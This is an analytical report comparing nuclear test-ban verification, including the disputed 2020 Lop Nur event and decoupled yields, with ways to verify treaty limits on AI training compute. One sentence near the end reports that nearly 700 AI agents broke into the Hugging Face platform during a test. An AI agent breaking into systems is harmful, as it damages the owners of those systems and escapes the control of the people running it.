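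China has more to learn from testing because it carried out only 45 tests between 1964 and 1996 and, according to SWP, recorded them with inferior instruments, which leaves it less data for checking computer models. Julien de Troullioud de Lanversin, a nuclear engineer in Hong Kong, says in *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* that China "needs [testing] much more than the U.S. does". Tong Zhao, an analyst quoted in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), suggests China might want low-yield weapons for a limited war, or warheads for hypersonic missiles.

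Tests between 100 tons and one kiloton are the most worrying, because a state could use them to check new designs. The monitoring system should identify the larger tests in that range if they are tamped, but a state might be able to hide every test in the range by decoupling it.

### The Senate vote of 1999

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 votes short of the 67 needed for ratification. The 1963 treaty had passed with 14 votes to spare, and the threshold treaty had passed unanimously.

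SWP names two of the objections, which were doubts that the American arsenal would stay safe and reliable without tests and that anyone could verify a ban in Russia and China. The verification objection had some force. A year after the vote, the organisation in Vienna had certified only three stations, and the prototype network had found no trace of the two sub-kiloton tests that India announced in May 1998. More stations could partly answer this objection, but no planned network would have detected tests of a few tons everywhere.

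Better detection could not have answered the objection about reliability. Hafemeister had tried to answer it two years earlier by pointing out that only one or two of the roughly 20 tests the United States used to hold each year were for reliability, too few to estimate any warhead's reliability statistically. A warhead that works nine times out of ten would still have about a 35 percent chance of passing ten tests in a row. The treaty also allows a state to withdraw if its supreme interests require it, so the United States could have withdrawn and tested again if it had found a serious enough defect.

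The vote did not lead to new American tests. Congress had adopted a moratorium in 1992, and both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration reaffirmed it. According to SWP, a clause still in force allows the United States to resume if another state tests. Tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea may already have met that condition, but an accusation against Russia or China matters more politically.

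### Accusations and withdrawals, 2019 to 2025

In 2019 the United States accused Russia of secret low-yield tests, and Russia denied it. *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*, a report by the Russian state agency TASS, says that Washington gave no proof and that the organisation in Vienna confirmed Russian compliance. But the monitoring system could not have ruled out tests of a few tons, so its data could neither support the charge nor clear Russia. The State Department was still making the charge in April 2025, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

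American statements about China were vaguer. In August 2019 the State Department said that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", wording that could also cover legal subcritical work. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* adds that the department complained in its 2020 report that China was blocking the organisation's access to data from its stations. The April 2025 report did not mention supercritical tests in China, although the event the United States now cites had happened almost five years earlier.

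Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Russia remains a signatory, and in December 2023 it completed the last of the 32 monitoring facilities on its territory. Floyd told Kommersant in November 2026 that Russia still operates its stations and sends their data to Vienna.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some listeners thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon played down the announcement. Russia's President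 Putin said his country would respect the ban until another country tested.

Many experts thought American tests would mostly help other countries. Those who spoke to Losey (2025) for *Experts* expected other countries to test too and catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States also could not test quickly. SWP cites planning figures of six to ten months for a simple test and two to three years for a fully instrumented one. By September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the administration had taken no active steps towards an explosive test that year.

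### The event of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". He said China had used decoupling to hide the tests. On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw said the 2020 test took place at 9:18 GMT, and cited a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded at the Makanchi station in Kazakhstan. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". He declined to tell NPR whether the United States had other intelligence.

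China's foreign ministry called the charges "outright lies" and a pretext for American tests (AFP, *China rejects US claims of secret nuclear tests*, 2026). Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's first statement that the monitoring system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). That statement did not clear China, because the system cannot identify tests this small. Floyd said in his second statement that the system's data alone could not establish the cause of the two small events it had recorded (CTBTO, 2026).

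Independent seismologists have not established whether the American claim is true. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, told NPR (2026) that he had found no sign in public data of an explosion near the test site. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, did find a signal from the Lop Nur region at 9:18. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as they would be after an explosion. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them, and that it could not locate the source precisely. According to Liang, NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

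Kitov reprocessed three days of data from the region by searching for signals like those of earlier events. His programme found 30 small events that no analyst had reviewed, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggests that many were mine blasts or other industrial activity. The official bulletin lists only one event in the area on 22 June, of magnitude 3.87 at 10:38, which Kitov considers too strong to be the alleged test. He estimates that the bulletin is complete for this region only above about magnitude 4, so it routinely omits smaller events.

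Analysts have good reference data for larger events at Lop Nur. Waldhauser, Schaff and colleagues (2004), in *Lop Nor Revisited*, determined precise locations for 19 underground tests there. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near the site resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past tests. The 2020 signal was about 110 times weaker than the 2022 signal, so analysts have much less to compare.

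SWP finds the double signal suspicious and suggests that the first part was an explosion in a cavity and the second was the cavity collapsing. But the organisation's two estimated positions are about 59 km apart, so if SWP is right, at least one is wrong by tens of kilometres. Errors that large are possible with signals so weak, but they would also make the positions poor evidence that either event took place at the test site.

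### How large it could have been

Any yield for this event is an extrapolation. Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996. Under the Balapan relation, magnitude 4.9 corresponds to about 4 kt. The same relation gives the following for a magnitude of 2.75:

log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27

which is about 0.005 kt, or 5 tons. This stretches the relation to a yield more than 700 times smaller than the smallest of those ten tests. If the tester did not reduce the depth in step with the yield, the slope is closer to 1 and the result is about 20 tons. SWP attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department.

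These figures are for a tamped explosion. The table multiplies them by different decoupling factors, none of which anyone has measured at Lop Nur.

| Assumed conditions | From 5 tons | From 10 tons | From 20 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| tamped | 5 t | 10 t | 20 t |
| tunnel-shaped cavity, factor 5–10 (Kitov) | 25–50 t | 50–100 t | 100–200 t |
| cavity in hard rock, factor 20–40 (Liang) | 100–200 t | 200–400 t | 400–800 t |
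| salt dome, factor 70 | 350 t | 700 t | 1,400 t |

The figures for salt are an outer limit, because China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. The remaining range, 5 to 800 tons, runs from a modest chemical blast to a useful weapon test.

SWP argues that 200 to 400 tons is too much for a legal experiment and therefore points to a nuclear explosion. But that yield assumes decoupling, and the main reason to assume decoupling is the suspicion that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without that assumption, the signal fits the detonation of a few truckloads of chemical explosives, or a small earthquake. Better measurements of decoupling would narrow the range of possible yields. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States recently imitated a decoupled nuclear test with conventional explosives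 in a tunnel.

An inspection soon after the event might have answered the question. By February 2026 almost 60 half-lives of argon-37 had passed, and xenon-133 had decayed away long before. Inspectors could still drill for longer-lived residues if they knew where to drill.

### Whether undetectable tests have emptied the ban

Yeaw calls the treaty "basically a fig leaf" because it cannot expose very small tests, but tests large enough to detect have become rare since it opened for signature. According to AP, states carried out more than 2,000 tests before then and fewer than a dozen since. India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed the treaty, carried out all the independently confirmed tests since then.

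The treaty does not fully explain why testing stopped. The Soviet Union stopped in 1990 and the United States in 1992, when both already had a great deal of test data. The United States now spends at least $10 billion a year maintaining its weapons without tests. China is stronger evidence that the ban matters. Of the five recognised nuclear powers, it had the most to gain from further tests, and it was still testing in July 1996. No station has recorded a test of that size at Lop Nur since.

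The American accusation, if true, also suggests that the ban had some effect. DiNanno said China concealed its tests because it knew they broke its commitments. On that account, China had to excavate a cavity and keep its tests to a few hundred tons, too small for a full-scale test of a boosted primary. A treaty with a 500-ton threshold would have allowed China to hold tests of that size openly.

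But if a government obeys a zero limit while its rival tests in secret, the rival gains knowledge that the government forgoes, and the government cannot prove the cheating. Suspicion alone can weaken the ban, as Trump's announcement showed. For more than two decades the unverifiable part of the treaty did little visible harm to the rest, but since 2019 it has let each side make a charge that the other cannot disprove. The restraint since 1996 is good evidence that states will obey a ban at yields others can detect, even when the ban also covers tests too small to detect. It doesn't show whether they obey the ban at those smaller yields, where compliance and successful cheating look the same.

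By November 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, including 35 of the 44 whose ratification is required. Of the other nine, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Signatories still have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) notes that the five recognised nuclear powers declared in 2016 that any nuclear test explosion would defeat that purpose. Floyd has proposed that China, Russia and the United States ratify together.

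The test site states could also check one another without waiting for ratification. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe each other's subcritical experiments. The detectors could show directly whether a chain reaction had become supercritical, even at yields too small for any seismometer to register. They would not cover an experiment that a government kept secret. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four powers to its Nevada site, but China and Russia declined.

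## What can be verified about AI development today

An agreement to limit AI needs a quantity that states can measure, as test ban negotiators used kilotons. Most proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) performed to train a model. Outsiders can already find the largest computing sites, and inspectors could visit declared ones. But most tools for checking what the chips at these sites compute are still at the research stage.

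### Why proposals count compute

Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well on its training data. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They use the amount of computation in training as a substitute for ability because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models.

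Large training runs also need equipment that is hard to hide. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which proposals usually count in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and need a building with heavy cooling equipment. Few companies can make such chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that governments can restrict access to chips much more easily than access to data or algorithms.

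Five kinds of evidence could help to verify a limit on compute.

| Means | What it shows | What else it reveals | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | who owns the chips and where they should be | how much computing power each company or country has | partial estimates exist; an international registry is only a proposal |
| Satellite images and power data | where large data centres are and roughly how big they are | other activity at the site | in use for large sites |
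| Inspection | whether the declared chips are there | the site's layout, equipment and security | feasible now, but no treaty provides for it |
| Records of chip use | what the declared chips have computed | code, data and customers, unless the method protects them | billing records in use; checks that could withstand a deceptive state are still research |
| Hardware that attests to its workload | that a chip ran an approved program or stayed within a limit | very little, in principle | basic functions on sale; treaty-grade versions are only proposals |

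### Finding the chips

A chip inventory starts with owners declaring how many chips they have and where. Inspectors then count a sample, and a registry records every sale or move. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this would be fairly easy for new chips, because fewer than 20 factories fabricate the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to inventory, since Scher and Thiergart knew of no central body that had tracked them.

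*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, to show how incomplete public information about AI chips is. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings that house only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If each is equal to an H100, that is enough for a thousand clusters of 1,000 chips.

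Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 km away. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method reveals only a rough location, which makes it less intrusive than a visit. But it relies on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect the key from a capable government. They expected new, secure chips to take at least two years.

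Satellites can find large data centres without the other state's cooperation. Analysts look for cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish an exact detection limit, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

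Electricity records can help, but the monitoring side usually has to get them from the utility. A steady load of 10 MW could come from a data centre, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. At 0.1 MW, the possible users include millions of ordinary businesses. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 0.15 MW. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would produce false alarms.

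### Checking what the chips do

A satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering users' questions. Checking this requires access to the site or to information from it.

Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and check that nobody moves the hardware. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start these inspections immediately if they agreed to give access. They cite Baker (2023) on the precedent for such shared monitoring in nuclear treaties. According to Ansari's summary, Wasil and colleagues (2024) also thought that physical inspections would need some further research but no fundamental breakthrough.

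Some past arms control monitoring was very intrusive. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither group needed to enter the factory, because a missile is large and has to leave through a gate. Inspectors outside a data centre could measure only power, heat and network traffic, which give clues about the computing inside but do not identify it reliably.

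Even inside a facility, AI inspectors would find it harder than chemical weapons inspectors do to tell whether work is prohibited, because sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect recruitment to be difficult. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

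Enforcing export controls on AI chips could give governments some early practice at verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established. It also suggests auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies supply to each customer, which export authorities do not yet do. These checks would help show whether the approved user still has the exported chips, and governments could later adapt them for an international agreement.

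Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from measurements such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy, but they tested it on cooperative users. Even if it were as accurate under a treaty, it would wrongly flag about 500 of every 10,000 permitted jobs, assuming it flags permitted jobs as often as it misses prohibited ones.

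A stricter method is compute accounting:

1. The operator declares every job that its chips have run.
2. During training, the system saves copies of the model at intervals, with digital fingerprints that would expose later changes.
3. Inspectors rerun parts of some jobs to check that they produce the declared results.
4. The operator shows that too little chip time is left over for a prohibited run.

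The last step requires nearly complete records. Suppose 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes up less than 1 percent of their time. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the year's chip time to rule out one such run.

Rerunning jobs would also expose the operator's code and data unless it took place in a data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that passes between a cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors can compare the record with the operator's declarations. The proposal does not cover undeclared clusters.

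Hardware that can attest to what it is running would give inspectors evidence without showing them the code. Nvidia's H100 can already produce a signed report on its software, using keys built into the chip. Ansari writes that the protected mode this relies on does not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, which include all large training runs. More ambitious designs add a secure processor in a sealed case beside the AI chip. The processor would count operations, and it would erase its secret keys if anyone opened the case.

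Ansari cites an assessment that no working prototype of a secure operation counter existed. He also cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to come into wide use. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one version of the sealed processor, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. Under either estimate, a treaty that took effect in 2026 would have to rely mainly on declarations, intelligence and people on site.

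### A draft treaty with numerical limits

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. The book's website includes a treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

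*Article IV* of the draft divides training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | the state reports the run to an international agency before it starts |
| below 10²² FLOP | free |

The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which means further training of an existing model. It counts any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. This is meant to cover the many existing models above the main limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 of them in mid-2025, and people around the world already have copies of some.

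For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to hand over its training code, estimate the total compute and give the agency supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, though the agency could extend the deadline. The agency could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Two-thirds of the treaty's Executive Council could authorise exceptions, including larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

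In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a revised version with the same numerical limits but stricter procedures. A run in the middle band would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and it could use only training methods on an approved list. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, each with a veto.

The ban would have applied to models that companies were already building. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous and better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute.

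The draft treaty also limits clusters of chips, because inspectors can count chips more easily than operations. Under *Article II*, the limit for an undeclared cluster is the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single large Nvidia server, the GB200 NVL72, exceeds this limit. Larger clusters must be in declared facilities under continuous monitoring. Under *Article VII*, monitoring can include inspectors, cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared jobs. If the agency cannot establish what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

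### Which runs outsiders could see

The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips and their useful speed. The H100's rated speed is 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the rated speed, 1,000 chips would reach the draft's ban in

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

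or about 29 days. Ten chips would reach the reporting level of 10²² FLOP in the same time. The table extends the calculation to other limits that governments or researchers have set or proposed. Its last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| Training compute | Where the figure appears | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | Power | Could outsiders find the site? |
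|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | the draft's reporting level | 10 | 0.01 MW | no |
| 10²³ FLOP | the draft's post-training ban | 100 | 0.1 MW | no |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | the draft's main ban | 1,000 | 1 MW | unlikely |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | level for extra duties in the EU's AI Act; ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10,000 | 10 MW | mostly yes |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | bans proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre | 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | yes |

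So outsiders probably could not find a site just large enough to break the draft's main ban in a month. They would have a much better chance with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, at least if the developer wanted to finish within a month, because a run of that size would take 289 days on 1,000 chips.

Satellite images can reveal a data center but not what its chips are running. Ten thousand chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, and the building would look the same before, during and after. Outside observation is therefore most useful for finding undeclared sites. At declared sites, inspectors still have to check how the operator uses the chips.

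In their notes on *Article V*, the drafters similarly describe clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to find and those of 10,000 as probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. They still set the limit for undeclared clusters at 16 chips, partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. They calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. These times assume faster, less precise arithmetic than the table uses. At the table's speed, they would be 18 days and five years.

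For clusters of between 16 and several thousand chips, the draft relies on each government to find them on its own territory, using sales records, compulsory reporting and police powers, while international inspectors oversee the search. This could work against a private company but is much weaker against a government that wants to run a secret project. The drafters acknowledge this and add intelligence gathering, protection for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

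They also suggest states could start with the sites that are easiest to find. Data centres with more than 100,000 chips would come under monitoring in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. They cite the 1963 treaty as a precedent. They say it left out underground tests because these were hard to detect, though that was only part of the reason.

### What compute checks miss

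Small training runs need too few chips to stand out from ordinary computing. Developers are also learning to train models across several sites, which makes the size of any one building a poorer guide to the scale of training. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may eventually have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

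Much research on algorithms needs few chips, so compute checks would not reveal it. Because this research can make any fixed limit on compute less effective over time, Article VIII of the draft restricts research into more efficient training, training across many sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose to verify this through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to make this conceivable. But inspectors would learn much more about people's work and contacts this way than by counting chips, and they still could not prove that nobody had made a discovery.

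A limit on initial training also misses later improvements. Developers can add abilities through post-training, which the draft limits separately, or by letting a finished model do more computing each time someone uses it. The draft sets no comparable numerical limit on this computing, called inference. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought models were not obviously capable enough for this difficulty to matter much, but they warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved.

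Direct tests of a model could catch some of these changes. Governments would need to know that they were testing the model the developer was actually using, and that neither side could steal secrets during the test. Scher and Thiergart also say the science of evaluating models is still in its early stages, so even an honest test of the right model could miss a dangerous ability.

### What governments have agreed

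As of mid-November 2026, no public account describes an international agreement that limits training compute. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't ban models based on their size. Developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs, but the government revoked it in January 2025. In Britain, companies voluntarily let a government institute test their models. Ansari found that all three approaches relied on developers' own reports of their compute, and that none included an independent technical check.

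China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade negotiations (Global Times 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington that week, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry described the same agreement as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a channel for communicating about incidents.

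On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue.

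None of these accounts mentions a limit on training, a count of chips or a right to inspect. The incident channel would depend on each government's willingness to report its own problems. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggests an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country could be one trigger. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

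On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought even these limited results might be close to the most that US-Chinese relations allowed.

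## Which lessons of the test bans apply to AI limits

Governments that negotiate a limit on AI training will have to choose, as Eisenhower did in 1959, whether to ban only what they can check or hold out for a broader ban. The test bans offer evidence for both choices, but not all of it applies to AI. A limit in kilotons allows the same size of explosion every year, while a fixed limit on computing would allow more capable models over time, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling.

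### The case for a narrow agreement

States have mostly limited weapons they could monitor with their own instruments and spies. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) traces this pattern through the arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. In the 1920s and 1930s, the naval powers limited large warships without any inspections because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. The same governments failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft. Superpower talks on a weapons freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks later succeeded because satellites let each side see the other better.

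By this reasoning, governments could reach an AI agreement sooner if it began with the largest data centres, which outsiders can already find. Daley examines an even less demanding agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither would have to cap its development. He considers this weaker than a cap but still useful because it would reduce the danger of surprise.

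Coe and Vaynman also give a reason to avoid rules that nobody can check. The more often a compliant state looks like a cheat, the harder an agreement is to sustain, because obeying it protects a state less from punishment. They cite Iraq, which had given up its banned weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use them to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

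A limited start can also make later steps easier. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first inspected research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker recommends that governments build an incomplete verification system for AI now, provided they can extend it quickly.

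### The case against

Khrushchev objected in 1959 that the Americans would keep testing wherever the ban did not apply. Both sides did so after 1963. Under the naval treaties, governments similarly spent less on large warships but kept arming in other ways.

A limit on training compute can also miss post-training and the computing that finished models do for their users. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, a form of post-training, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in a model's original training. He adds that distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another way around the limit. He cites the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

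A ban would also make training harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as they are legal. Under a ban, a state that wanted to cheat would probably spread the work over many smaller sites of, say, 5,000 chips each. Satellite detection today is therefore a poor guide to satellite detection under a treaty.

A narrow scope can last a long time, as it did at the IAEA. The agency's standard safeguards focused on facilities that states had declared, partly because negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any others. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under those safeguards. Governments fixed the gap only after they discovered in 1991 how close Iraq had come to a bomb, partly through work in buildings next to declared ones. Baker attributes the delay partly to agreements that left too little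 room for change.

How much these objections matter depends on the agreement's purpose. The 1963 treaty let weapons development continue, but it reduced the fallout the public feared. An AI agreement meant to give warning could likewise be worth having even if it missed some activity. But if the aim is to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, one evasion may defeat it.

### How fast a fixed threshold weakens

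Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, through better algorithms and better training data. If they need g times less each year, then after t years a limit of T FLOP allows a model that would have required this much computing when governments set the limit:

T × gᵗ

If training becomes 3 times as efficient each year, then after three years a run at the draft treaty's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. If it becomes 6 times as efficient each year, the same run could achieve what would have taken about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. At the faster rate, a run that the draft allows could therefore match one of them within three years.

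Nobody knows the true rate of algorithmic progress in AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI, describes the standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, as about 3× a year for 2012 to 2023. MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and obtained 16× to 60×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6×, with results from 1× to 50× depending on the models compared. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. The published estimates that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1× to 300×, including their error margins.

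The table shows how far some of these rates would lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years. Its last column gives the number of H100 chips needed to reach the lowered limit in 29 days, at the speed assumed earlier.

| Gain per year | Source of the rate | What 10²⁴ FLOP would then be worth | Limit needed to hold ability steady | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | laboratory experiments, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²² | 90 |
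| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 37 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 5 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 1 |
| 16 times | MIRI, low end | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | less than 1 |

If governments keep the limit fixed, it permits more capable models every year. If they lower it to compensate, it soon covers training runs that nobody can find. Cut by a factor of 6 each year, the limit would fall within about 2.3 years to what 16 H100s can do in a month, and the draft lets anyone own that many without declaring them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as thresholds fall. By contrast, nuclear tests became easier to detect over time, because the explosions stayed the same while seismologists' instruments improved.

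The table may be too pessimistic about small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains from better algorithms depend on the size of the run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they may have been only 20-fold in a decade, or about 1.35-fold a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the same period. If much of the benefit appears only in large runs, a cap would itself slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the 2.2 in the table is an extrapolation from them by five orders of magnitude.

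The faster estimates have problems too. Companies often do not publish how much computing they used, and models soon reach the top scores on the tests researchers use to compare them, so some trends rest on a handful of models. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, may also explain part of the gain. Epoch AI cites a small language model that kept 97 percent of a larger one's abilities using 3 percent of the training compute. Under a ban, small developers could still distill existing large models, but they would have no new, larger ones to distill.

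Scher and colleagues chose a low limit, which leaves a margin for such progress, but how long the margin lasts depends heavily on the rate of progress, which is disputed. A hundredfold margin would last about 4.2 years if progress is threefold a year, 2.6 years if it is sixfold and 2 years if it is tenfold.

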